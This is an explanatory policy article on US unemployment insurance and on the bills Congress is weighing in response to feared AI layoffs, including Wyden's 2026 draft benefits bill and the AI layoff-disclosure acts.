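# Wyden's October 2026 unemployment bill and other Congressional responses to feared AI layoffs

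## How unemployment insurance works and where it falls short

On 23 October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, released the draft Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would raise US unemployment benefits, make them last longer and extend them to more workers. He also released a draft tax on data centers. In the committee's press release announcing both, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), he said, "Americans feel the looming fear of AI job losses."

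Other members of Congress want to tax AI companies, subsidise retraining, or make employers report layoffs caused by AI. Unemployment insurance is the baseline for all these proposals. This joint federal and state programme, which dates from the 1930s, pays part of lost wages to eligible people who lose a job through no fault of their own. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, from the research group Equitable Growth, describes its two purposes, which are to support households between jobs and to sustain spending in a recession, when many people are out of work at once.

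### Who runs it and who pays

States run unemployment insurance, each writing its own law within federal limits and handling its own claims. The amount and duration of a person's benefits therefore depend heavily on where they live, as Blake noted in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (2026).

Employers pay for nearly all of unemployment insurance. They pay a state payroll tax that funds regular benefits, the first stage of payments, which lasts up to 26 weeks in most states. Under a system called experience rating, a business whose former workers have drawn a lot of benefits pays a higher tax rate than one that seldom lays anyone off.

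States differ even more in how much pay they tax. Florida taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, at rates from 0.1 to 5.4 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Significant Provisions of State Unemployment Insurance Laws* (2026). An employer there owes between $7 and $378 a year for each full-time employee. Washington State also has a top rate of 5.4 percent but taxes the first $78,200, so an employer can owe up to about $4,220 per employee. A small tax base leaves a state with little in reserve when a recession comes. After the 2007–2009 recession drained their funds, many states cut the share of wages that benefits replaced, according to Equitable Growth.

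Federal money pays for the offices, staff and computers that run unemployment insurance. The Labor Department divides it among the states each year under guidelines such as its *Fiscal Year 2027 State Workforce Agency Unemployment Insurance Resource Planning Targets* (2026).

### Who qualifies, for how much and for how long

A claimant must have lost the job through no fault of their own, be looking for another, and have earned enough beforehand. States measure those earnings over a base period, usually the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. The required amount varies by state. California accepts $1,300 in a single quarter, while Michigan's main test requires at least $5,328 in the highest-earning quarter and wages in a second quarter. The usual base period also leaves out the most recent earnings. A graduate who starts work in July 2026 and loses the job in November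 has no earnings in that period, unless the state allows a later one as an alternative, as many do.

People must keep looking for work while they receive unemployment benefits. Since July 2026, Michigan has required them to report at least three separate job searches every week, according to the State of Michigan's *Updates to the MES Act are now in effect* (2026).

Each state then calculates a weekly benefit amount, which is what a fully unemployed claimant receives per week. Most formulas are designed to replace about half of previous pay, but every state sets a ceiling, and in some states it is so low that the formula hardly matters. The table below applies the January 2026 rules to a worker with no dependants who has earned $1,000 a week all year.

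| State | Weekly formula | Ceiling | This worker's weekly benefit | Weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1/26 of the best quarter's wages | $275 | $275 | 12 | $3,300 |
| Mississippi | 1/26 of the best quarter's wages | $235 | $235 | 26 | $6,110 |
| Washington | 3.85% of the average of the two best quarters | $1,152 | about $500 | 26 | about $13,000 |

A wage of $1,000 a week is below the private-sector average, which was about $1,310 in November 2026. The gap between Florida and Washington benefits widens at higher wages. Someone who earned $2,500 a week would still get $275 a week in Florida, or 11 percent of their old pay. In Washington they would get $1,152, or 46 percent, which is about four times as much. If AI displaces well-paid office workers, low benefit caps would replace a smaller share of their income than of lower-paid workers' income.

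States also differ in how long they pay benefits. Arkansas and Florida stop at 12 weeks, while Massachusetts can pay for up to 30. Within a state, the number of weeks often depends on the claimant's earnings record, so a person with patchy work may qualify for fewer than the state's maximum. Georgia, for example, provides between 6 and 26 weeks.

### How Congress can impose standards on the states

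Congress does not write the states' benefit rules, but it can make it expensive for a state to ignore its conditions. The instrument is a second payroll tax, this one federal. Employers owe 6.0 percent on the first $7,000 that each employee earns in a year. If the state's unemployment law meets the federal conditions, they can subtract a credit of up to 5.4 percentage points. For one employee who earns at least $7,000, the sum is:

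- Tax before the credit: 6.0% × $7,000 = $420
- Credit: 5.4% × $7,000 = $378
- Tax due: $420 − $378 = $42

So an employer with 1,000 such workers owes $42,000 in a state that complies and $420,000 in one that does not. If a governor defied the conditions, every business in the state would owe ten times as much federal unemployment tax, and the extra money would go to the US Treasury, not to the state's unemployed. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1937, in *Steward Machine Company v. Davis*.

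It has influenced state tax law. Every state in the Labor Department's table taxes at least the first $7,000 of pay and has a top rate of at least 5.4 percent. More than a dozen have a top rate of exactly 5.4 percent.

Congress has asked much less of states on benefits, though. One of the conditions in section 3304(a) of the Internal Revenue Code forbids states from cutting off claimants for being in state-approved training. None sets a minimum weekly amount or number of weeks, so Florida can stop benefits at 12 weeks and its employers still get the full credit. The draft text of the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would add a 26-week minimum to these conditions.

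The threat of losing the federal tax credit puts somewhat less pressure on states than it once did. The $7,000 taxable wage base has not changed since 1983, and the $378 credit now equals about 0.7 percent of a $52,000 salary. A state legislature that disliked an expensive new condition could consider refusing it, but this would probably still be a bad bargain because the state would also risk losing its federal administrative money.

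### Extended benefits

When unemployment in a state is high, claimants who use up their regular benefits can receive extended benefits for up to 13 or 20 more weeks. Congress created this programme in 1970 so that the extra weeks would not need a new vote each time. Payments begin automatically when the state's unemployment passes a level set in law, called a trigger.

The triggers use two measures of unemployment. The insured unemployment rate is the number of people on regular benefits as a share of the jobs the programme covers. The total unemployment rate, the one usually reported in the news, comes from a household survey and includes jobless people who have never claimed benefits. Most triggers also require unemployment to have risen.

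| Measure | Level | Required rise | Extra weeks | Must states adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate, 13-week average | 5% | At least 20% above the average for the same weeks of the past two years | Up to 13 | Yes |
| Insured rate, 13-week average | 6% | None | Up to 13 | Optional |
| Total rate, three-month average | 6.5% | At least 10% above the same months of either of the past two years | Up to 13 | Optional |
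| Total rate, three-month average | 8% | At least 10% above the same months of either of the past two years | Up to 20 | Optional |

National unemployment is far below these levels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports a total rate of 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Weekly Claims* (2026) reports an insured rate of 1.2 percent at the start of August, less than a quarter of the compulsory trigger.

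The compulsory trigger depends on the insured rate, which counts only people on regular benefits. A state that makes benefits hard to get, or ends them after 12 weeks, therefore lowers the rate that would trigger extra weeks. The required rise can also cut off the extra weeks in a long slump while jobs are still scarce, because unemployment that has been high for two years or more is no longer rising. Equitable Growth blames flawed triggers for the programme's very limited part in past recessions. Congress has instead passed temporary expansions nine times, most recently in the pandemic.

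Some workers also don't get the full 13 weeks, because federal law limits extended benefits to half of a person's regular total, or four-fifths where the 20-week trigger is on. Someone with 12 weeks of regular benefits in Florida would get six more. The Florida worker in the table above would therefore collect $1,650 in extended benefits, compared with about $6,500 for the Washington worker.

The federal government and the state normally split the cost of extended benefits evenly. A state that adopts an optional trigger must therefore pay half the cost of any benefits it activates, which is a reason not to adopt one. Wyden tried to change this in 2023 with a bill that would have raised the federal share from 50 to 100 percent, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. senators introduce bill seeking changes to unemployment insurance program*.

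### Who receives benefits and who is left out

About one unemployed person in four receives state unemployment benefits. *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment* (2026) reports that 1.85 million people were receiving them in the last week of February 2026, and that 7.57 million people were unemployed that month. The paper was published by the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group for workers that has endorsed Wyden's bill.

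Some of the three-quarters of unemployed people who receive no benefits were never eligible. New entrants to the labor market, including recent graduates, have no earnings record, and people returning after years away usually have no recent earnings. Gig workers and other independent contractors are not covered because no employer pays the payroll tax for them. Many part-timers earn too little in the base period to qualify, and some states exclude people who can only work part-time. Some states also deny benefits to people who had to quit because of illness or a lack of child care.

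Nearly four in ten recipients exhaust their benefits before they find work, Horsley reported in *It's taking longer to find a new job after losing one* (2026). In November, 1.9 million people, or 28 percent of the 6.9 million unemployed, had been jobless for 27 weeks or more, which is longer than regular benefits last in almost every state.

Other unemployed people could probably collect benefits but don't apply. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 Bureau of Labor Statistics finding that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people had not applied. Researchers say the reasons include confusion about the rules and laborious applications.

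How much of this is the programme's fault is disputed. NELP notes that the number of unemployed people rose by nearly 700,000 between January 2025 and February 2026 while the number on benefits barely changed, and it blames state rules for much of the gap. Its best evidence is the contrast between states. Unemployment rates in Oregon and Florida both rose by 0.9 points during 2025, but the number of people on benefits rose 17.9 percent in Oregon and fell 12.8 percent in Florida.

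NELP's comparison is suggestive, but it does not separate unemployment caused by layoffs from unemployment among people who cannot find a first job, and only layoffs produce many claims. Virginia's 27 percent increase in recipients, the largest of any state, followed a wave of federal layoffs.

Another, simpler explanation for low national claims is that few people are losing jobs. New claims fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the fewest since 1969 (ABC News, *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969*, 2026). In a Richmond Federal Reserve analysis, *What Unemployment Insurance Claims Can — and Cannot — Tell Us*, Macaluso (2026) also found that the benefit rolls had been shrinking almost entirely because fewer people were joining them. Those who did join were staying longer. About 11.7 percent of claimants left the rolls in a given week, a quarter below the 2022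 rate, and a typical spell on benefits lasted 8.2 weeks, up from 6.5.

The unemployment rate fell because people stopped looking for work or never started. In the household survey, slightly fewer people had jobs in November 2026 than a year earlier, and the labor force had shrunk by about a million.

People now expect unemployment insurance to support workers who lose out because of AI. If companies respond to AI by laying off established staff, the programme will cover most of them, at least partly and for a while. If companies hire fewer people instead, those who lose out will mostly be young and will get nothing. Equitable Growth says research has not settled how AI is affecting entry-level jobs, but the exclusion of these workers from benefits is well documented.

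Supporters of unemployment insurance disagree about how much it can do. Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, a policy brief for NELP, argues for thorough repair before the next crisis. She points to the spring of 2020, when new claims jumped from 211,000 a week to 6.6 million and nearly every state's computer system crashed. She adds that most of the remedies date from a bipartisan commission's 1980 report. Equitable Growth wants many of the same repairs but expects less from them. It argues that the programme was built for workers between jobs and for ordinary recessions, and that even an improved version would fall short if whole occupations disappeared.

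### Advance notice of mass layoffs

Unemployment insurance starts after a job ends. A separate federal law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, covers the weeks before. It requires most employers with 100 or more full-time workers to give 60 days' written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff to the workers or their union and to state and local officials. A closing counts if at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs. A layoff counts if it affects at least 500 people at a site, or at least 50 who make up a third of its workforce. An office of 600 can therefore cut 150 jobs without giving notice. The law makes exceptions for natural disasters, unforeseeable business circumstances, and some failing companies that are still trying to raise money. An employer that breaks the law can owe each worker up to 60 days of pay and benefits, but workers have to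 sue for it because the Labor Department has no power to enforce the act. The notice does not have to give a reason for the cuts, so the federal rules produce no count of layoffs due to AI. Employers also don't have to give notice of hiring freezes or of jobs they leave empty when people quit.

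## Strengthening insurance for anyone who loses a job

The Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would set national minimums for unemployment benefits, extend benefits when unemployment is high, and pay an allowance to many people who now get nothing. Almost all of this aid would be available to unemployed people regardless of why they are out of work, so claimants would not have to show that AI was the cause. The exception is transition wages, a new payment for displaced workers in education or retraining.

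| Title of the bill | Main changes | Does the aid depend on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Regular benefits | At least 26 weeks, higher weekly payments, wider eligibility | No |
| II. Extended benefits | Full federal funding, new triggers, more weeks | No |
| III. Retraining | Transition wages and a scholarship pilot | Yes, for transition wages |
| IV. Jobseeker allowance | Payments to people outside regular unemployment insurance | No |
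| V. Taxes | New treatment of unemployment benefits in the earned income credit | No |

### Higher and longer regular benefits

Title I would add new standards to the conditions that a state must meet for its employers to receive the federal tax credit.

Section 101 of the Senate draft would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. Florida and Arkansas would have to more than double their 12 weeks. Georgia, which now pays some claimants for as few as six weeks, would have to give them at least 26.

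Section 102 would require states to pay a weekly benefit of at least 75 percent of the claimant's average weekly wage in the highest-earning quarter of the base period, up to the state's ceiling. Most states now aim for about half. Section 103 would raise the ceiling to at least two-thirds of the average weekly wage in the state. The Labor Department would determine the statewide average each October for claims starting the following January, so the minimum ceiling would rise with wages.

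Take a worker who earned $19,500 in the best quarter, or $1,500 a week, in a state where the average weekly wage is $1,200 and the ceiling is as low as the bill allows:

- Formula amount: 75% × $19,500 ÷ 13 = $1,125
- Ceiling: ⅔ × $1,200 = $800
- Weekly benefit amount: $800, the lower of the two

Over 26 weeks this worker could collect $20,800. Florida would currently pay the same person $275 a week for 12 weeks, or $3,300.

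The next table applies the bill's minimums in the same state to workers with steady wages, and compares the results with Florida's current rules.

| Weekly wage | Benefit under the bill | Share of wage | Florida benefit now | Share of wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $375 | 75% | $250 | 50% |
| $1,000 | $750 | 75% | $275 | 28% |
| $1,500 | $800 | 53% | $275 | 18% |
| $2,500 | $800 | 32% | $275 | 11% |

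In any state with the lowest permitted ceiling on benefits, workers who earned more than about 89 percent of the state's average wage would get less than the full 75 percent. A well-paid office worker in Florida would get far more than today but would still lose most of their income.

The best-quarter rule favours people with uneven earnings. A landscaper who earns $700 a week in the summer quarter and $200 a week for the rest of the year averages $325 a week, but would get $525 a week under the bill's formula. States that base benefits on the best quarter already favour such workers, but at their usual rate of about 50 percent the landscaper would get $350.

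Even without the changes in title II, a 26-week minimum would also strengthen extended benefits. Current law limits most people's extended benefits to half of their regular total, so a Florida claimant's extra weeks would rise from six to 13. Longer regular benefits would also raise the insured unemployment rate and make the compulsory trigger easier to reach.

### Combining benefits with part-time work

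Under section 104, a state could not turn claimants away because of the hours they wanted, as long as they were looking for at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours, whichever was less. A parent who used to work 24 hours a week could therefore look for a 12-hour job and still qualify.

Section 104 also covers people who find some work while they are on benefits. They could claim for any week in which they earned less than their weekly benefit amount, and the state would have to ignore earnings of up to a third of that amount. For the worker with the $800 benefit, the state would ignore about $267. If this worker earned $500 one week, the sum would be:

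- Earnings that count: $500 − $267 = $233
- Benefit for the week: $800 − $233 = $567
- Total income: $500 + $567 = $1,067

The table shows the effect at other earnings levels if the state ignored only the minimum and cut the benefit by a dollar for each dollar earned above it.

| Part-time earnings | Benefit | Total income |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $800 | $800 |
| $200 | $800 | $1,000 |
| $500 | $567 | $1,067 |
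| $790 | $277 | $1,067 |
| $800 | $0 | $800 |

A little work would pay well, but after earning $267 a week the worker would gain nothing from extra hours. Once earnings reached $800, the worker would lose the last $267 of benefit all at once. States could soften this by ignoring more earnings when calculating benefits, because the bill sets only a minimum.

### Who would newly qualify

Section 105 would bring a worker's latest earnings into the base period. States would have to use the last four completed quarters, either for everyone or for people who would otherwise fail to qualify. A graduate who started work in July 2028 and lost the job in November could then count their earnings from July to September. Those earnings would probably be enough to qualify in California. In Michigan, where the main test also requires wages in a second quarter, the graduate would still fail unless section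 112, which covers the minimum level of prior employment, changed the test.

Section 105 would also help people who lost earnings because of illness, injury, disability, or unpaid or reduced-pay leave for medical, parental or caregiving reasons. States would have to look back at least four more quarters for qualifying wages. A parent who returned from a year's unpaid leave and soon lost their job could qualify on wages from the year before the leave.

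Other sections would widen the list of good reasons for leaving a job and cover victims of violence or harassment. The bill also has sections on student workers, school employees and people in labor disputes. Section 113 deals with who counts as an employee, which matters to gig workers.

Section 108 would abolish the waiting week, the unpaid first week of a claim. This would most help people who find work quickly. For people who use up all their benefits, a waiting week delays payment but usually doesn't reduce the total.

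Two more sections cover programs that some states already run. Short-time compensation lets an employer cut everyone's hours instead of laying some people off, and pays the workers part of the lost wages. Self-employment assistance supports unemployed people while they start a business.

Title I also includes an allowance for dependants and a section on emergency enhanced benefits, both of which Wyden has proposed before. The version of his earlier bill described by the Senate Finance Committee (2023) set the allowance at $25 a week for each dependant, which would give a claimant with two children another $1,300 over 26 weeks. It also offered federal money to replace 100 percent of lost wages, but only during major disasters and public health emergencies, so a wave of AI layoffs would not trigger those payments.

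### Extended benefits and the 52-week question

Title II would have the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits, which it now normally splits with the states. States would have much less reason to refuse the optional triggers. The title would also revise the triggers, add weeks of benefits when unemployment is high, and change how states calculate each person's total extended benefits. It would exempt these benefits from automatic federal spending cuts and address what happens when a claimant moves to another state.

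News reports leave it unclear how long benefits could last. Cunningham wrote in CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) that the bill would "double" benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. Blake, drawing on the CBS report, put the threshold at 8.5 percent and compared the 52 weeks with the current 26. Both accounts suggest that 52 weeks is the total.

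That comparison leaves out existing extended benefits. In a state with the optional 20-week trigger, a worker can already collect up to 46 weeks of benefits when unemployment is at least 8 percent and rising. If 52 weeks were the total, the bill would add only six weeks there, and would require a higher unemployment rate. The 52 weeks are more likely extended benefits, on top of 26 weeks of regular benefits, because Section 203, which would make the increase, concerns "the number of weeks of extended benefits".

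This reading would also reconcile two other figures. Blake wrote that transition wages could last up to 26 weeks, but also cited a report in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, that income support could last up to two years. Regular benefits of 26 weeks, extended benefits of 52 and transition wages of 26 add up to 104 weeks, or two years. The match could be a coincidence, but if the 52 weeks included regular benefits, the total would be only 18 months.

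The difference is large for someone who stays unemployed throughout:

| Rule | Regular weeks | Extended weeks | Total weeks | Total at $800 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current maximum without the optional 20-week trigger | 26 | 13 | 39 | $31,200 |
| Current maximum with the optional 20-week trigger | 26 | 20 | 46 | $36,800 |
| Bill, if 52 weeks is the total | 26 | 26 | 52 | $41,600 |
| Bill, if 52 weeks are extended benefits | 26 | 52 | 78 | $62,400 |

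Blake gives only the 8.5 percent level, although a bill that revises the triggers would presumably also add some weeks at lower rates. National unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026 and would have to more than double to reach 8.5 percent.

### The jobseeker allowance and the tax credit

Title I would do little for people who have never had a job, because they would have no earnings even in a more generous base period. Title IV would create a jobseeker allowance for people outside regular unemployment insurance. The Senate Finance Committee says the allowance would ensure that nobody "falls through the cracks", and mentions gig workers in particular.

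It is therefore the part of the bill best suited to a slump in hiring. Equitable Growth argues in another paper on unemployment insurance that new and returning workers need to be able to search for jobs or retrain productively, however AI changes the labor market.

Wyden's earlier bill set the allowance at $250 a week from 2027, with additions when unemployment was high, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. Recipients would have had to look for work. At $250 a week, a graduate who searched for six months would receive $6,500. Florida now pays a laid-off worker with years of experience at most $275 a week, so without the higher ceilings in title I, that worker would get at most $25 a week more than the graduate.

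Title V, "Tax Fairness for Displaced Workers", concerns the earned income credit, a federal tax credit for low-paid workers. Unemployment benefits do not currently count as earnings for this credit, so a low-paid parent who loses a job can also lose part of the credit. The name implies a change in the claimant's favour.

### A new version of an older bill

Wyden had proposed much of this before the current alarm about AI. The 2023 version of his Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act required 26 weeks of benefits, 75 percent wage replacement and coverage for part-time workers. When Wyden and Bennet reintroduced it in July 2025, they still justified it by the pandemic. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) said the pandemic had shown that the system could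 not protect workers from financial devastation. In his October 2026 statement, Wyden uses nearly the same words about financial devastation but names AI as the threat.

| | Earlier bill | October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Senate sponsors | Wyden and six others | Wyden, Schumer, Bennet and Warren |
| Minimum regular benefits | 26 weeks at 75% of wages, up to a ceiling | The same |
| Order of the text | Extended benefits first | Regular benefits first |
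| Help for people outside the system | Jobseeker allowance of $250 a week | Jobseeker allowance |
| Retraining | No transition wages | Transition wages and a scholarship pilot |
| Start date | 1 January 2027 for most provisions | 1 January 2028 for the main benefit standards |

Two bipartisan commissions recommended similar repairs in 1980 and 1996, which gives supporters an answer to anyone who calls the bill a panic over AI. But the age of these ideas also hurts Wyden's case, because the benefit levels have no particular connection to AI. He proposed 75 percent and 26 weeks for ordinary recessions, and has not explained why the same numbers would suit workers whose whole occupation is shrinking.

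The 2028 date also limits the bill's value as a precaution. States could adopt the main standards earlier but would not have to, so Florida's current limits could still apply during a wave of layoffs in 2027. People still unemployed in January 2028 could benefit from some of the changes, because the 26-week minimum applies to weeks of unemployment after that date, not only to new claims.

The October text is a draft. CBS and Blake reported that senators had "introduced" the bill, and the text contains that word, but Senate offices prepare this wording in advance. The draft has no bill number and leaves blank the name of the committee that would receive it. The advance copy of the U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025) had the same blanks. The official text from the U.S. Senate (2025) filled them in with a number, S. 2312, and a date, 16 July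 2025. That bill went to the Finance Committee, and BillTrack50 lists no action on it since.

A narrower change became law twelve days before Wyden reintroduced the bill. The 2025 budget act denied some federal unemployment benefits to people who had earned more than $1 million in the period that states examine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*.

Wyden's announcement gives no cost estimate for the new draft. The Congressional Budget Office normally has to produce one only after a full committee approves a bill. About 5.7 million unemployed people were not receiving state benefits in February 2026. If all of them had drawn $250 a week, the jobseeker allowance would have cost roughly $1.4 billion a week, or $74 billion over a year. The real figure would be lower, because many would not qualify or apply.

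State funds would be the first to pay for higher regular benefits. In Florida, a worker who earned $1,000 a week and used up their benefits would cost the fund $19,500 instead of $3,300, provided that the state's average weekly wage is at least $1,125. Florida can now collect at most $378 a year per employee from an employer. Paying for that one claim would therefore take a year's maximum tax on about 52 employees, compared with nine today. Florida would almost certainly have to tax employers more. Wyden has separately proposed a data center tax to help fund aid to workers.

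### Why supporters would ignore the cause of a layoff

The supporters' best argument is that unemployed people have the same bills to pay whether they lost their jobs to AI, a foreign competitor or a recession. Congress can therefore improve the insurance now, without knowing how many jobs AI will eliminate or proving which ones it already has. Evermore makes this case for NELP, arguing that a working unemployment system would be necessary whether AI causes layoffs, changes people's work or closes whole industries.

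With a general programme, Congress also doesn't have to guess who will need help. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* gives the example of radiologists, whom many people once expected AI to replace. If Congress had subsidised their wages or retraining, it might have spent the money on a group that did not need it. Help for people starting their careers could also go to the wrong group if AI turned out to hurt mid-career workers instead.

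The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers' interests, also wants Congress to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason". Its paper *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* warns that a separate AI programme would need its own eligibility rules and enough money to be effective, and could depend on Congress to keep renewing it. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, had these problems. The Labor Department had to certify that a group of workers had lost their jobs because of trade before any of them could get help, and it stopped accepting new groups in July 2022, when the programme's legal authority ran out.

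Supporters also point to the danger of building a programme during a crisis. When the pandemic began, too few people could get unemployment benefits, payments were too small and they ended too soon. Evermore describes how Congress responded with three temporary programmes, one to cover excluded workers, one to add weeks of benefits and one to increase weekly payments. In NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss*, she adds that state agencies had to run all three with old technology and funding at a 50-year low. Organised criminals had worked out how to steal the money by the time payments were going out.

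Wyden's bill would put permanent versions of all three remedies into law. The jobseeker allowance would cover excluded workers, title II would add weeks, and title I would increase payments. States would not have to design them while millions of people were applying.

This is a strong argument for acting early, but the bill addresses only part of the problem. Evermore's account of 2020 is as much about failing computers and understaffing as about benefit rules, and none of the bill's section headings concerns computers or staffing. NELP also wants to rebuild the Employment Service, the public network of local job offices, and the Economic Policy Institute wants better delivery and data systems. Without such improvements, the agencies that struggled in 2020 would have to run two more programmes, transition wages and the jobseeker allowance. Higher payments would also do little for the many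 eligible people who never apply.

The case for ignoring why someone lost a job is more convincing for income support than for retraining. Someone between two similar jobs mainly needs money for a few months, while someone whose skills have lost their value may need a year or more to learn new ones. Equitable Growth notes that unemployment insurance was never designed as a retraining programme. A general system could offer longer support to anyone who needs to change occupation, but the bill ties its longer support to technology.

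### Where AI would still have to be the cause

Transition wages would go to people who had lost their jobs to what the Finance Committee calls "AI disruption" while they studied or retrained for better-paid work. Blake describes the condition more broadly, as displacement by technological change. A warehouse worker replaced by an ordinary conveyor system would qualify under Blake's description but perhaps not under the committee's. The scholarship pilot would help pay tuition for workers in job-training programmes, according to a Roll Call report cited by Blake.

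States already have to let people in approved training keep their unemployment benefits, so transition wages would mainly give them more weeks of pay. If those wages matched the weekly benefit amount, 26 extra weeks would be worth $20,800 to a worker who gets $800 a week in benefits.

A mistake about the cause of a layoff could then change how much money a worker receives. Suppose two accountants lose their jobs on the same day and enrol in the same nursing course. One worked for a firm that had bought AI software, the other for a firm that had lost its biggest client. Both would receive the same regular and extended benefits, but only the first could collect transition wages. Supporters of general aid want to avoid this kind of distinction.

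Many cases would also be less clear than these. An insurer might introduce an AI claims system in March, lose a large customer in June and lay off 40 claims handlers in July. Or the insurer might use no AI, but lose the customer to a rival that had used AI to cut its prices. In the second case AI caused the layoffs, but nobody could tell that from the employer's records.

Officials could decide such cases in several ways, each with its own errors:

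- **Ask the employer.** It knows most about the decision, but might blame AI to help its former staff, or deny it to avoid bad publicity.
- **Certify groups of workers.** The Labor Department could investigate each layoff, as it did for imports. This would be more thorough but slow, and people might need to start a course before they had an answer.
- **List affected occupations.** Workers would get a quick answer, but the list would include some people who had lost their jobs for other reasons and miss some whom AI had replaced.
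- **Accept the worker's account.** This would be the fastest method, but most laid-off workers never see the plans and budgets behind the decision.

WARN notices would not help officials decide, because employers do not have to give a reason in them.

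## Counting AI layoffs before deciding what to do

Two bipartisan Senate bills would make employers disclose when AI has contributed to job cuts. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would have large companies and federal agencies report to the Labor Department every quarter. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would add a statement about AI to the WARN notices that employers already send before mass layoffs, and would pay for better statistics and forecasts. Neither bill would give money to unemployed people. The sponsors want Congress to know how many jobs AI is eliminating, and where, so that it can choose a suitable remedy.

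The Clarity Act's sponsors disagree about what the count will show. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the bill with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. In a statement from Senator Warner's office (2025), Hawley said AI was "already replacing American workers" and cited projections that it could push unemployment to 10–20 percent within five years. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat who co-leads the House version, is less sure. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes her as saying "We don't yet know when, how or to what extent" AI will transform work. Members who disagree this much would struggle to agree on a new benefit or tax, but they can all support a count.

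In June 2026 Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning reviewed six bills on AI and jobs in GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*. Most of the bills aim for better data, more training or both. Besides the Clarity and PREPARE acts, the six are:

- The Workforce of the Future Act, which would combine a federal study of AI's effects on jobs with training grants.
- The AI Workforce Training Act, which would give employers a tax credit for teaching staff to use AI.
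- The Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act, which would fund training for workers whom automation is likely to displace.
- The Economy of the Future Commission Act, which would give a commission seven months to identify expected changes in employment and 13 months to recommend laws, including on unemployment insurance and taxes, according to GovCIO's *Lawmakers Eye Coordinated Strategy for AI Workforce Development*.

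In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, went further and released a 269-page draft of a general AI law. It would affect how employers manage layoffs, according to *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. Warner also has a voluntary alternative, the Workforce Transparency Act, listed in the American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*.

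The table compares the reporting duties in the two main bills.

| | Clarity Act | PREPARE Act (layoff notices) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Listed companies, federal agencies, and private companies that the Labor Department selects | Employers that must give notice of a mass layoff under the WARN Act |
| How often | Every quarter | Once for each mass layoff |
| To whom | The Labor Department, which publishes the results | Workers or their union, and state and local officials |
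| Test | The job impact is "substantially due" to AI | AI was a "substantial factor" in the layoff |
| Who defines the test | Nobody | The Labor Department, in guidance |
| New penalty | None | None |
| Stage | Senate committee since November 2025; House version introduced June 2026 | Senate subcommittee hearing in July 2026 |

### Quarterly reports under the Clarity Act

The text of the U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) asks each covered employer for four numbers about its US workforce:

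- people it laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work
- people it hired because of AI
- jobs that someone held during the previous quarter and that it has decided not to fill because of AI
- people it is retraining because of AI

After each quarter ends, employers would have 30 days to report and the department would have 60 days to publish the totals. A company that laid people off in August would report them by 30 October, and the public would see the totals by 29 November. Every other quarter, the department would also estimate AI's net effect by comparing jobs created with jobs lost.

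Listed companies and federal agencies would have to report. The department would have 180 days to decide which private companies to include, taking account of their workforce, revenue or industry, and would have to let those companies submit data confidentially. The bill gives listed companies no such protection, and it requires the department to publish the data behind its reports. Unless the general rules on statistical confidentiality prevented it, a listed company's AI layoffs might appear on a government website, which gives the company a reason to keep the number low.

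A company that ignored the law would face no fine, and its workers could not sue. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but prosecutors would struggle to prove a lie about what was "substantially due" to AI because the bill doesn't define the phrase.

The Senate bill was still in the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee on 1 September 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*. Jacobs, Democrat Steven Horsford of Nevada and James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam, sponsor the House version. The U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9352.

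### Layoff notices and forecasts under the PREPARE Act

Senators Jim Banks of Indiana and Jon Husted of Ohio, both Republicans, introduced the PREPARE Act in December 2025 with Democrats Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire and John Hickenlooper of Colorado. Section 204, in the copy of the text at AGORA's *S3339 AI Workforce PREPARE Act 2025* (2025), deals with layoff notices. If AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, the employer's notice would have to:

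- state that AI was a substantial factor
- describe the type of AI and how the employer used it
- estimate the percentage of the job losses attributable to AI
- describe anything the employer had done to retrain staff before the layoff

The Labor Department would have 300 days to explain how to judge whether AI was a substantial factor and how to estimate the percentage. Employers would have to comply starting one year after the bill became law. A good-faith statement would be enough, even if the estimate later proved wrong. The existing penalty for failing to give notice would remain, but a court would have to decide whether it applied to a notice that left out AI.

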